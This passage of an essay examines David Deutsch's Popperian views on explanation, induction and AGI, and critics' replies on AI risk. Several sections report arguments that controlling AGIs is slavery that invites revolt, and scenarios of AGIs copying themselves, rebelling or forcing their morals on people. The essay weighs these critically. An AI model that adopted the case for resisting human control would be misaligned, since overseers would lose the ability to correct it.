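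Deutsch also argues that scientists reject most theories without testing them. His example is the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold. It is testable, but nobody is likely to test it, because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. There are infinitely many theories like it, too many to test. Popper's 1934 rules do not exclude the grass cure, so Deutsch's demand for an explanation adds to them. A Bayesian can reply that she gives the theory a very low prior, though that prior presumably comes from explanations of what colds are and what grass does. But a remedy can work even when nobody knows how. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still disagree about how they work.

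### Hard to vary

Another weakness of the grass cure is that changing one kilogram to two, or grass to clover, would make the theory no worse. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch turned this into a general test. A good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would destroy its power to explain.

His main example is the seasons. In a Greek myth, Hades, the god of the underworld, abducts Persephone, and she has to return to him for part of every year. While she is away, her mother Demeter grieves and makes the earth cold. The details are arbitrary. The myth could instead say that Persephone escaped and comes back each spring to take revenge on Hades by driving the heat out of his kingdom into the world above. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has summer during their winter, they could have added that Demeter sends the warmth to the far south. People could adjust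 the myth to any discovery about the seasons, much as Adler could adjust his psychology to any patient.

The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis leans at about 23.4 degrees, so each hemisphere tilts towards the sun for half the year. Outside the tropics, the sun's height above the horizon at noon is 90 degrees minus the latitude, plus 23.4 at midsummer or minus 23.4 at midwinter. Athens is 38 degrees north, so its noon sun stands at about 75 degrees in June and 29 in December. If we ignore the atmosphere, the light reaching level ground is proportional to the sine of that angle, so it is about twice as strong in June as in December. At 38 degrees south, the same calculation puts midsummer in December. That prediction follows from the geometry, so nobody can remove it and keep the rest of the explanation. Changing the tilt would alter the height of the noon sun, the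 length of the days and the latitude at which the midsummer sun stops setting.

The tilt theory also has what Deutsch calls reach, the ability to solve problems beyond the one its creators had in mind. They devised it to explain seasons on Earth, but it applies to any planet. Mars, whose axis leans about 25 degrees, has seasons too. Deutsch points out that physicists predicted the first nuclear explosion although nobody had ever seen one. He thinks they made the prediction by deducing consequences from an explanation, not by extending a pattern. A theory with reach can still be false. Newton's theory applied to Mercury as well as Uranus, but it got Mercury's orbit wrong.

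Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, contrasts reach with the performance of the machine-learning systems of the time. Elton had earlier trained a system to predict the properties of molecules, using data on explosives and propellants. It predicted a high explosive energy for a sugar molecule. The system had found a pattern among the molecules in its data, but it had no explanation of why they explode, which could have shown where the pattern stops applying.

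### Can anyone measure it?

Nobody has an agreed measure of how hard an explanation is to vary. Elton notes that one must first restrict the permitted variations, because with enough additions and deletions any explanation can turn into any other. He distinguishes internal variability, which is how far people can change a model without changing its predictions, from external variability, which is how much they must change it to fit new data. For external variability, he turns to Kolmogorov complexity. For internal variability, he proposes the size of the "Rashomon set", the set of models that fit the data about equally well. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.)

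The size of this set depends on how we count models. The Demeter myth has as many equivalents as there are gods if each god who might be grieving makes a separate model, but none if all those stories count as the single hypothesis that some god is grieving. Carnap's probabilities depended on the choice of language in the same way, and Solomonoff's depend on the choice of machine.

*The Worldview of David Deutsch*, a LessWrong discussion, describes hardness to vary as a form of Occam's razor that is more subjective than counting the length of a program. In *David Deutsch: A new way to explain explanation*, a discussion of his 2009 talk, one reader likewise took it to mean only "lacking unnecessary details". Another gave the counterexample of the theory that everyone just acts in their own interest, which contains no unnecessary detail but which people can stretch to fit anything anyone does.

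This is a good counterexample to the reader's definition, but Bayes' rule already penalises such a theory. If the theory allows ten actions equally, it gives each a probability of 0.1, so a rival that gave 0.9 to the action that occurs becomes nine times more probable relative to it. A Bayesian can also penalise the Demeter myth by dividing one prior among all the gods who might have been responsible. So the two camps often reject the same theories. *The Worldview of David Deutsch* points out that neither criterion explains why simplicity should be a sign of truth, which is what the bridge engineer wanted to know.

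Deutsch has his own objection to measuring simplicity by program length. In the interview with Naval, he argues that physics determines what is simple for a computer, so people cannot use simplicity to choose among theories of physics. He cites quantum computers, which make some previously complex tasks simple, and thinks this refutes Solomonoff induction. That conclusion is too strong, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though slowly, with a program of fixed length. The length of any theory's shortest program therefore differs by only a limited amount between the two, as it does between any two universal machines. Quantum computers can still do some calculations much faster, which would matter to anyone who had to find a theory in a finite time.

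### People as universal explainers

Deutsch compares minds with universal computers, which can all run the same programs and differ only in speed and memory. In the 1980s he extended this idea to physics, and argues that a computer could simulate any physical object, including a brain, to any level of detail. The Oxford Martin School (2012) published his abridgement of "Creative Blocks", which concludes from this argument that AGI must be possible.

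He then proposes that explaining has a similar threshold. A universal explainer is a being that can create any explanation that can be created, and Deutsch holds that all people are universal explainers. He thinks apes are not, and cites research on gorillas, which learn useful behaviour from one another without understanding what it is for. A machine could also be a universal explainer, but it could not understand anything that people could never understand.

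On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked Deutsch how his claim fits with the differences between people. He cited a survey that placed 21 to 24 per cent of American adults at the lowest level of literacy, where people cannot do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that such a difficulty could be in the hardware, as with brain damage, or in the software, meaning the ideas a person has acquired. That may be true, but if he can attribute every failure to one or the other, it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against his claim.

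The comparison with computers supports only part of Deutsch's claim. Anyone who can follow instructions could work through any program with a pencil, given unlimited time and paper. But a clerk could carry out every step of a calculation in general relativity without understanding gravity or being able to invent the theory. So Deutsch's claim that creativity is all or nothing is a further conjecture, about an ability he says nobody yet understands.

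### The year 2000

In "Creative Blocks" (*Aeon* magazine, October 2012), Deutsch claimed that research on AGI, in his sense of the term, had made no progress in sixty years. He blamed a false philosophy that says minds obtain theories by extrapolating from experience.

His counterexample was the calendar, on which he correctly expected the long run of "19"s to end in 2000. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch adds that he also expected 17,000 years to pass before anyone saw a "19" again, although nobody had ever experienced such a gap. A learner that recorded only the first two digits of the year would not have expected the change. After 10,000 days of "19", Laplace's formula gives a probability of 10,001/10,002 that the next day will bring another, even if the next day is January 1, 2000.

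The readers who blamed the learner's method wanted to give the learner richer data. Given every year from 1900 to 1999, it could detect that the last digit returns to 0 after 9 and that the digit before it then rises by one, and extend this rule to 2000. One reader pointed out that it could also infer that the first two digits never change, which would make the next year 1900. Solomonoff's predictor would presumably give 2000 a higher probability than 1900, because a program that adds one each time is very short.

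So the learner can get the right century without knowing why people number years. But more data of the same kind is not always enough. In the autumn of 1793, French officials began dating documents "Year II" instead of 1793, because the revolutionary government had adopted a new calendar. A learner that only counted years would have missed the change, but one that had followed the government's debates might have expected it. An inductivist can therefore ask again for richer data. However, a learner with limited time cannot study everything, so someone or something has to guess that the debates matter to the calendar and the price of bread does not.

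Inductivists sometimes say that the future always resembles the past in that both obey the same laws of nature. Deutsch calls this statement empty because every proposed law, true or false, implies that the past and the future both conform to it. The statement therefore cannot help anyone choose between laws.

### A program to explain dark matter

Deutsch argues that nobody can specify an AGI by its outputs, so its programmers would have to know how creativity works. Someone who orders a program to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit can list some correct answers and check that the program gives them. But someone who orders a program to create a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity astronomers use to account for the motions of galaxies, cannot list the acceptable explanations without creating them first.

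But a customer can specify a test instead of a list. Someone who doesn't know that 37 times 43 is 1,591 can still order a program that finds two whole numbers greater than 1 with that product. One of the essay's readers proposed the same approach for dark matter, using a program that would generate hypotheses at random, work out their consequences and compare these with the astronomical data. The program would be slow, but the customer would not need to know the answer in advance.

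This defeats the argument as Deutsch stated it, but a weaker version survives. Endless theories as arbitrary as the grass cure would fit the astronomical data, so the program would also need a test for good explanations. If Deutsch's own criterion, "hard to vary", is the right test, then an AGI programmer would still be missing, among other things, a way to turn it into a procedure that a computer can carry out. Elton's attempt shows how difficult that is.

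Deutsch makes a related argument about evolutionary algorithms, which produce many candidate programs, keep the best and vary them again. He objects that the judges of these programs would need the ability they were looking for, at least if the aim were to pass Turing's test of conversing like a person. A reader replied that natural selection had produced human intelligence without any intelligent judge. It only had to favour organisms that did slightly better than others. This seems to refute the claim that only an intelligent judge could guide such a process, though evolution took billions of years.

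### Where new hypotheses come from

Deutsch's main objection to Bayesian accounts of the mind is that updating probabilities cannot produce a new hypothesis. Bayes' rule starts with a list of mutually exclusive hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 1. Updating moves probability among those hypotheses, and the total remains 1. If the doctor left the fungus off the list, updating cannot add it.

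Reserving some probability for "something else" only postpones the difficulty. Suppose that in 1900 an astronomer trying to explain the oddity in Mercury's orbit gave a probability of 0.7 to unseen matter near the sun, 0.2 to a small correction to Newton's law and 0.1 to something else. To update the 0.1, he would need to know how probable the observed orbit was if the explanation was something else, and he could not calculate this without knowing what that explanation was. When Einstein proposed general relativity in 1915, the astronomer would have had to give it a share of the 0.1, but Bayes' rule does not determine how large a share. *The Worldview of David Deutsch* grants that there is "some truth" in Deutsch's complaint that the alternative to a given hypothesis has no definite content.

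Solomonoff answers this objection by including every computable hypothesis from the start. A computer can calculate the predictions of general relativity, so a program that does this had a positive probability long before Einstein was born. Evidence could then raise that probability. This fully answers the objection for an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power.

Being able to list every hypothesis doesn't help a real reasoner much, because the reasoner still has to find a good one. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, which is only enough for about twelve characters of ordinary text. A computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would need about 40,000 years. Some of the strings, run as programs, would never finish, so the computer would have to abandon them without knowing what they would have printed.

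Nobody proposes searching this way. The reader who called creativity a search guided by experience noted that beginners at chess consider many bad moves, while grandmasters rely more on memory. He also argued that, given the no-free-lunch theorem, the only shortcut is learning from other problems. Deutsch's essay does not refute this reply either, since nothing in it shows that guided search could not create explanations. But the reply describes a research programme more than a theory of creativity, because it does not explain how a searcher recognises that a new problem resembles an old one when the resemblance is not obvious.

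Conscious Entities' *Why no AGI?* (2015) applies the objection to Popper, whose followers also have to choose which of countless hypotheses to consider first. The post suggests that people simply recognise promising ideas, and that no rules could capture this ability, since someone has to recognise a thing before applying a rule to it. A commenter replied that this regress could stop at something built into the brain. That seems right, because a camera that opens a door does not need a rule for recognising its own electrical signals. But the objection still applies to Popper, because conjecture and refutation describes well what people do with ideas once they have them, but is no better than Bayes' rule as a method for coming up with them. Deutsch partly concedes this when he says that Popper's philosophy alone will not provide the answer.

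The objection also does not settle whether evidence can support a hypothesis that is already on the list. Howard Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* in *Physics Today*, admired much of Deutsch's discussion of machine intelligence. But he considers Deutsch and Popper's view "deeply problematic" if they mean that evidence cannot raise the probability of a scientific law.

### The objection restated for language models

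In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, Thomas (2025) applies the objection to modern AI. Thomas defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system creates explanatory knowledge, and competence as the ability to use that knowledge to solve problems. By these definitions, many current systems are highly competent but not very intelligent. Legg and Hutter's measure counts only success in achieving goals, regardless of how a system achieves them.

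A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, given the text so far. Its design, its vocabulary (*V*) and the greatest length of text it can take in (*L*) determine a family of possible models:

$$\mathcal{H}(A,V,L)=\{\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t}) : \theta\in\Theta(A)\,\}$$

Here *A* is the design, *x*₍<*t*₎ is the text so far, and *θ* is the model's adjustable numbers, which may take any value in the set Θ(*A*). Training changes *θ*, so it selects a member of the family but cannot enlarge the family. Thomas concludes that training only reweights existing options, and that engineers have to change the design to add new ones.

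The mathematics is correct, but a fixed family can still be rich. A universal computer has a fixed design but can run every program. A human brain has a fixed design in much the same sense, and Deutsch thinks there is no limit to what it can explain. To show that training cannot lead to a particular explanation, one would have to show that the explanation lies outside the family. The members of this family are ways of continuing a text, not theories about the world, so a model could write down a new theory of dark matter without any change to *θ*, just as a person can state a new theory without a different kind of brain.

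Thomas has a stronger argument about cause and effect, which draws on the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose that two switches are each on half the time and are in the same position in 80 per cent of observations. The first switch might control the second, or the second might control the first, and the observations would be the same. But if someone forces the first switch on, the second will be on 80 per cent of the time if the first controls it, and only 50 per cent of the time if the second controls the first. Observation alone can't determine which switch is in control, so a learner needs either an experiment or a causal assumption.

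This argument counts against learning by passive observation alone, but not against Bayes' rule, because a Bayesian can consider both causal hypotheses, flip the switch and update on the result. AIXI would do something similar if the answer affected its reward.

### One missing idea

Deutsch thinks that AGI is a problem for philosophy, not for computer science or the study of the brain, and that "just a single idea" may stand between people and the solution. He argues that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, but their DNA differs only slightly, so the information needed for this ability must fit into that small difference. One reader of the essay found a gap in the argument. If intelligence needs four components and apes have three of them, the genetic difference would account for only the fourth, which might be useless without the others. A programmer who discovered the fourth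 would still have to build the three that humans and apes share.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term AGI, replied to Deutsch in *The real reasons we don't have AGI yet* (2012). He agreed that AGI is possible and that it differs from programs built for a single task, but he did not think researchers were held back by a lack of Popper's philosophy. He blamed weak hardware, a lack of money and the difficulty of combining many components when the behaviour of the whole depends sensitively on each one.

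Goertzel's first two reasons have held up well. Hardware and funding have grown enormously since 2012, and AI systems have become far more capable without any general conversion to Popper's philosophy. His third reason has held up less well, because much of the progress came from training large networks by fairly uniform methods rather than from carefully combining many different components. Deutsch can reply that none of these systems is an AGI in his sense, and that greater capability is not progress towards one. But his prediction then depends on telling whether a machine has created an explanation or only produced one, and his essay offers no test for that.

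## The Popperian case against fears of AI, and the replies, 2012 to 2026

Deutsch expects people to build an AGI, in his sense of the term, one day. He thinks the task is very hard and sees no sign that anyone is close, according to the summary of his talk in Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*. But he and his followers argue that an AGI would not be the kind of threat that Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe. They argue that it could have no thoughts that humans couldn't understand, that it could not think well while serving a single fixed goal, and that its better understanding of the world would improve its morals. They also argue that it would be a person, so people should give it rights instead of trying to control it.

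Elliot Temple, a philosopher who helped Deutsch with *The Beginning of Infinity*, argues more briefly that research on controlling AGI is an implicit bet that Popper is wrong. A reader put this argument to Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, in the comments under his *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022). Häggström called Temple poorly informed and declined to discuss the argument. It seems mistaken, though, because the case for AI risk requires foresight and a fixed goal but not induction. Popperians therefore need arguments about AGIs as well as about induction.

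Deutsch doesn't claim to have proved anything of the kind. In Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), he says that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of it.

### Universality

Some people fear that an AGI would be to humans as humans are to insects. Deutsch answers this in "Beyond Reward and Punishment", and the argument has the following steps:

1. Any universal computer can run every program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory.
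2. A human brain is a universal computer, and all thinking is computation.
3. So people can think anything that an AGI can think, unless they lack the speed or the memory.
4. Technology can give people the same speed and memory as an AGI.
5. So no AGI could surpass people in kind, and none need surpass them in degree.

The astronomer Martin Rees believes that some ideas may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2022, Deutsch replied that any special organ needed for such ideas would be another part of the brain, affecting the rest through electrical and chemical signals, so a device that computed the same signals could do its job. This reply supports the claim that engineers could extend people's minds, but it implies that someone might be unable to have a certain thought until they had the device.

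*David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, raises the doubt that if there were something people could not think of, they could not think of it to check. Deutsch answers doubts like this by saying that anyone who claims a limit must explain why it exists, since otherwise one could just as well suppose that a robot had replaced the podcast's host a minute earlier. This demand is fair, and nobody has met it for human understanding, so universality remains an unrefuted conjecture, which is all a Popperian would ask for.

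Most critics attack the inference that AIs would be safe because they would be equal in kind to humans. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch wrote that in every important sense humans and AIs "will never be other than equal". Häggström objected in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons* that military power is one important sense in which they could be unequal. In the comments on his blog, he added that if being a universal explainer protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. A reader protested that Deutsch had never said humanity was indestructible. That is true, but Deutsch does use universality to dismiss particular fears about AGI, and the chess example counts against that argument.

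People have also conquered others whose minds were no different in kind. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro and fewer than 200 Spaniards captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, who had an army of tens of thousands nearby. If people are universal explainers, the Incas were too, and within a few years some of them were fighting with captured horses and weapons, but by then the Spanish had taken their capital.

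### A thousand times human speed

A mind running at 1,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in about nine hours. Temple accepts that an AGI could have hardware that fast, but thinks it would only be about as useful as 1,000 people.

This may be too low or too high, depending on the work. Suppose a project would take one person 1,000 days, and 100 of those days are for steps that must be done one after another. A thousand people would still need about 101 days, because they can share only the other 900 days of work. One mind that thinks a thousand times as fast would need one day, but it would also need about 101 if the 100 days were spent waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set. A thousand people would also have different ideas and catch one another's mistakes, which Popper thought essential to science.

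Copying could matter more than speed. It takes about twenty years to raise and educate a scientist, whereas a copy of an AGI would start with everything the original knew. Deutsch told Naval that people exaggerate both the problem and the opportunity that copying presents. Two copies on one computer would each get half the memory and half the processing time, and a second computer costs money. He expects the copies to add a great deal of creativity but not to cause an explosion.

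The cost of hardware limits how fast AGIs could multiply, but they might still multiply quickly. Suppose a suitable computer costs $100,000 and an AGI earns $200,000 a year after expenses. If every AGI spends its earnings on computers for new copies, their number doubles every six months, and one AGI becomes about a million in ten years. The human population took 37 years to double, from 1950 to 1987. The growth of AGIs would slow as chip factories fell behind demand and wages dropped, but Deutsch's point about cost doesn't show that this would happen early.

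His claim that technology can equalise speed and memory also has a timing problem. If someone builds a computer faster than a brain, Deutsch says, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking, as they have done since they invented writing. But an AGI would already be software, so its owner could move it to a faster computer in an afternoon. To speed up a person as much, engineers would have to move much of the brain's work to a computer or copy the brain into software. They could build fast computers long before they could do either. If people had to wait 20 years for the upgrade, an AGI running at 1,000 times human speed would have had the equivalent of 20,000 years to think.

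*The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that Deutsch confuses what a mind could do in theory with what it does in practice. He does distinguish the two, since he always makes an exception for speed and memory, but he treats the exception as minor. If his argument is right, it still offers some comfort, because people could eventually understand anything an AGI discovered, as the Incas learned to ride horses.

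### Adults who cannot read a licence

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, objected to universality on different grounds. In *Contra David Deutsch on AI*, published on the podcast's website on 17 January 2022, he argued that the theory "cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". He raised both points when he interviewed Deutsch that month.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel gave the example of a cat that wants to get through a door. It has never seen another cat open one, but it climbs onto a countertop, jumps at the handle and finds out whether the door opens, which looks like a conjecture and a test. Deutsch credited the behaviour to the cat's genes. He said that a wolf chasing a rabbit also meets a pattern of trees it has never seen, and its inherited program copes with them, but another wolf would do the same in its place. He added that animals can't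 tell each other a story about a wolf.

Popper gave animals more credit. He liked to say that the amoeba and Einstein both learn by trial and error, although only Einstein looks for his own errors. Even if a cat has a little creativity, that does not refute universality. All universal computers can compute the same things, even though simpler calculators differ in what they can compute. Likewise, there could be many degrees of intelligence below the human level and no higher kind above it.

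The challenge about people, based on the literacy survey, is more serious. Deutsch said that if 24 per cent of the population cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence, the cause is definitely software and not hardware. He compared these adults with his colleague Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to learn it. If most jobs required Mandarin, Hall would be badly paid, and people might wrongly blame his brain. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate, and they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

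Patel then asked why identical twins adopted by different families have IQ scores that correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on different days. Deutsch replied that the studies cannot control for everything. He suggested that IQ might depend on how adults treat a child between three and a half and four and a half, and that parents might respond unknowingly to some trait the twins share. He is right that a correlation does not establish a cause in the brain's hardware. But his alternative is easy to vary, in his own sense of the phrase. The ages could be five and six, the trait could be anything about a child's appearance, and the story would explain the scores just as well. He offered it only to show that other causes are possible, which does not show that hardware makes no difference.

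Who is right about the twins may not matter for AI risk. If the whole difference between an adult who cannot find an expiry date and the physicist who founded quantum computing lies in their ideas, then ideas alone can make one universal explainer far more effective than another on the same hardware. An AGI with better ideas than any person's could have a similar lead, and faster brains would not remove it. People would have to learn the ideas, and Deutsch told Patel that for someone from a very different culture this can mean learning much of a civilisation.

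### Whether a creative mind can keep a fixed goal

The machine that turns everything into paperclips combines great ingenuity with a goal that it never questions. Deutsch thinks this combination is impossible, for these reasons:

1. To create new explanations, a mind must be free to consider any idea.
2. Goals are ideas too, so a creative mind can criticise its goals and replace them.
3. A mind that cannot criticise its goals is worse at solving problems that it did not expect.
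4. So an AGI with a fixed goal will either give up the goal or lack the ingenuity to be much of a threat.

Deutsch illustrates this with chess. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 has come from narrowing the program's attention to moves likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could choose the most interesting move instead of the winning one, or invent another game. Programmers who removed its ability to have such ideas would remove what made it an AGI.

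Deutsch's evidence that a fixed goal weakens a mind comes from prehistory. For hundreds of thousands of years people were able to innovate but invented almost nothing. He argues that their cultures trained them from childhood to conform, until they could not even want anything new. He remarks that when creativity went wrong in this way, it led to stasis, not to a planet of paper clips.

This history is a conjecture. The writer Matt Ridley emphasises the effect of population on the rate of progress, though Deutsch replies that it has never been the biggest factor and cites ancient Athens. The comparison with a paperclip machine is also weak, because the cultures Deutsch describes suppressed new methods as well as new aims. Making a better axe broke their rules, whereas a paperclip machine would use a better way to make paperclips. People can also be creative in pursuit of a goal they did not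 choose. Around 1940 the Soviet aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev and his team designed a successful bomber while they were prisoners of the secret police, solving problems that nobody had foreseen. They might have done better as free men, but a machine could be dangerous without being as creative as possible.

Defenders of the case for AI risk also reply that a mind can revise its means without revising its final goals. The machine that wants only to calculate digits of pi, for example, can consider the idea that digits are worthless and work out what would happen if it adopted that idea. It would calculate fewer digits, so it keeps its goal. Nothing prevents it from having the thought, but it has to judge the thought by some standard, and its only standard is the number of digits. Readers asked Häggström whether an aligned AGI, one whose makers had matched its goals to their own, could think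 everything that a human could. He said yes, because otherwise it would not be an AGI.

Deutsch would deny that the pi machine is thinking. In his view, a mind's standards are also conjectures, which it invents and improves like its other ideas. At the end of his interview with Patel, he warned young people against making their short-term goals serve a long-term one, because if the long-term goal is wrong, they may not find out until they are dead. This is good advice for people, who care about many things and can discover that one aim is spoiling the others. The pi machine has only one goal, so it could never discover this. The real disagreement is whether such a machine could also be good at explaining the world, and neither side has an example to support its view.

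People are the only creative minds anyone has studied, and they sometimes abandon aims that nature gave them. Monks give up sex, and hunger strikers refuse food. This supports Deutsch's argument against a machine that wants paperclips for ever, but it is not reassuring, because it means a creative mind can end up with aims very unlike those its origins favoured. Human desires evolved because they led to descendants, yet many people now use contraception. Deutsch himself says that nobody could prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think. If so, nobody could prove that an AGI which starts out kind will remain kind, or guarantee that it will be safe.

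Someone can reject the Popperian case and still be calm about AI. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples*, Pinker agrees with Hume that a goal is neither intelligent nor unintelligent, so designers have to supply it. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that people will get better and better gadgets but no omnipotent superintelligence. He agrees with Bostrom about goals but disagrees about how far one kind of intelligence can extend.

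### Better explanations and better morals

Deutsch is a moral realist, meaning he thinks moral claims can be true or false whatever anyone believes. Some of his followers base an argument about AI on this. They say people discover moral truths as they discover scientific ones, by proposing explanations and criticising them, and that this is how people came to reject slavery. A mind much better than ours at explaining would therefore know more about right and wrong, and would act on what it knew. They conclude that a machine could not master physics without also seeing that murder is wrong and caring about it.

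Even if moral realism is true, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows for a machine that knows murder is wrong but has no motivation to avoid it. The followers' argument works only if understanding a moral truth gives a mind some motivation to act on it, and if that motivation is stronger than the machine's other desires. Some people who become convinced that eating meat is wrong stop eating it, but others continue.

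Skill at explaining one subject also seems unlikely to carry over to morals. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark both won Nobel prizes in physics, and both supported Hitler. A follower of Deutsch can answer that they lacked moral knowledge, and that their later campaign against Einstein's theories was itself bad science. But their prizewinning work was good science, and it did not keep them from supporting Hitler or campaigning against Einstein's theories.

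"Beyond Reward and Punishment" contains a larger counterexample. Deutsch says that early people had the full mental potential of people today and yet were "monstrously inhuman" in what they thought. For hundreds of thousands of years, the ability to create explanations did not give them decent morals. He can reply that they made hardly any scientific progress either, so knowledge and morals stagnated together and later improved together. That reply is consistent, but it implies that an AGI's intelligence alone would not guarantee good conduct, because its conduct would depend on the culture it grew up in.

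Deutsch's own statement of his optimism is more careful than the argument about superintelligence. *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, by the science journalist John Horgan, quotes him as saying that "all evils are due to a lack of knowledge". A plague fits this description because nobody knows how to cure it, and an attack by a malicious AGI could fit it too, because its victims did not know how to stop it. Deutsch's claim implies that the right knowledge would have prevented the attack, but not that the attacker would have been good or that the victims would have learned enough in time.

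People might also find it hard to live with an AGI that was morally better than they are. A slave owner in 1800 would have regarded a powerful abolitionist as a disaster. If an AGI discovered that people today are doing something equally wrong, perhaps to farm animals, it might stop them by force. Popperians would expect it to try persuasion first, as they would expect of another person.

### Persons, slaves and children

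For Deutsch an AGI would be another person, and most of what he recommends follows from that:

1. All thinking beings create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, so an AGI would be a person.
2. To force a person's thoughts into serving someone else's goal is slavery.
3. Slaves are entitled to rebel, and sooner or later some do.
4. Members of an open society have no inherent tendency to violence.
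5. So people who try to control AGIs do wrong and invite a revolt, and they can avoid a catastrophe by giving AGIs full rights and the same place in the culture as everyone else.

Deutsch concedes that AGIs could be as dangerous as humans, and he expects some of them to be criminals and enemies of civilisation. He also includes "mentally warped (or enslaved) AGIs" among the weapons that could threaten civilisation's survival in the wrong hands. *AGI Isn't Close*, an essay that draws on Popper and Deutsch and was an entry for the Future Fund Worldview Prize, goes further than Deutsch and calls all the fear surrounding AGI unnecessary.

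Temple uses stronger language about slavery, calling it appalling that researchers want to design "friendly" AGIs. He regards this as an attempt to build in mind control. Häggström replied that the same argument would also make it wrong for parents to raise children to share their values. He added that people get their goals from genes, upbringing and everything else that has happened to them, and that he is happy with his own. An AGI might be equally happy with goals that its makers chose.

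The comparison with children works only up to a point. Deutsch objects to raising a child who lacks the mental capacity to choose his own path, which ordinary parents do not do, but he doesn't object to influencing a child. He also told Patel that people may be born with some of their mental software, and that this software can change. If that is acceptable in a baby, a designer could presumably give an AGI some initial sympathy for people, so long as it could change its mind later. The remaining dispute is whether the designer may make that sympathy permanent. Someone who fears extinction has a reason to make it permanent that parents lack, because an AGI might think a thousand times as fast as everyone else, and no child will.

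Deutsch's remedy also depends on people knowing how to bring up an AGI. He told Naval that people become criminals today even though society puts all its effort into preventing it. He blames much of this on coercion, and defends a philosophy called Taking Children Seriously, which holds that adults should persuade children instead of forcing them. If he is right, few people today raise children as they should, and the first AGIs would probably be brought up badly too.

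Copying AGIs changes what happens when a good upbringing fails. Suppose that one AGI in 100,000 turns violent. If people brought up a million of them separately, about ten would be violent, and the others could help to police them. If all million were instead recent copies of one AGI, they would probably behave alike, so there would be a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million violent AGIs, with no other AGIs to restrain them. The average number of violent AGIs is ten in both cases, but in the second there might be no decent majority, which Deutsch's remedy depends on.

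The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone could punish a robot, because the robot or its owner could always restore it from a backup. Deutsch answers that a running copy needs hardware, so it has to share the original's possessions, and courts could fine an AGI to reduce the hardware it could afford. He compares an AGI that copies itself to escape punishment with a gangster who sends his men to commit crimes and take the blame, a case existing law already covers. These laws would be reasonable if courts were more powerful than the AGIs they tried.

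Voting is harder to arrange, because a million copies with a vote each could outvote a city. Deutsch accepts that the rule of one person, one vote would have to change. He expects this to be manageable "with a bit of goodwill", and notes that immigrants and children have human rights without the vote. But children can vote when they grow up, and immigrants can become citizens and vote. A copy that could never vote, because too many others resembled it, would lack the full rights that he thinks AGIs need to have no cause for revolt.

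### How much danger Deutsch accepts

All four arguments rest on confidence that people who keep creating knowledge can solve their problems in time. Patel challenged this on the Dwarkesh Podcast, citing the economist Tyler Cowen's point that destroying things costs much less than building them and that weapons keep getting cheaper. Deutsch answered that people have become safer throughout the history of civilisation. They could once do nothing about plagues that killed a third of the population, or about an asteroid on course for Earth. He also said that people could destroy themselves by making enough wrong choices, and that calling this impossible would contradict the universality of the human mind.

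Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from a jar, in which a white ball is a harmless technology and a black one destroys civilisation. Deutsch replies that each white ball reduces the number of black ones left in the jar, because the new knowledge also helps people protect themselves. Suppose the first draw has a 1 per cent chance of being black. If that risk never changes, civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred draws. If each draw makes the next one 5 per cent less risky, the chance of survival rises to 82 per cent, and if each makes the next 1 per cent more risky, as Cowen's point might suggest, it falls to 18 per cent. So the disagreement is about whether knowledge makes people safer faster than it makes weapons cheaper, and the answer could differ from one technology to another.

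Deutsch accepts that some research can reasonably be delayed. When Patel asked about experiments that make viruses more dangerous, Deutsch said it would be reasonable to study how to make laboratories more secure first. He agreed that a temporary ban could also be reasonable in principle, but was very suspicious of stopping every laboratory until it met some standard. Advocates of caution about AI could accept most of this and argue with him about the standard.

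Deutsch's arguments also concern only AGIs in his sense, so they don't show that powerful programs that are not people would be safe. Patel asked him about a program that learned from financial history and made its owner a trillion dollars on the stock market. Deutsch replied that the valuable thing would be the owner's idea of how to search for profitable trades, just as the idea is what is valuable when someone invents the paperclip. He added that most value in an economy comes from a kind of creativity that no program short of an AGI could have. He may be right about who deserves the credit, but that doesn't change how much money the program would make for its owner.

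## Whether the growth of knowledge can be forecast, 1957 to 2026

The Popperian critics have another objection to the case for AI risk that doesn't depend on what an AGI would be like. Anyone who says that AI will probably cause a catastrophe this century is predicting what people will discover, including how to build such machines and how to control them. Popper argued that nobody can know future discoveries in advance.

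### Popper's argument against historical prediction

Popper used the word "historicism" for the idea that social science should find the laws by which history unfolds and use them to foretell its next stages. By 1935 he had arguments that this was a poor method, but he admitted that they did not refute it. In his 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which *Can we predict the future course of history* quotes, he announced that he now had a refutation "for strictly logical reasons". It runs as follows:

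1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

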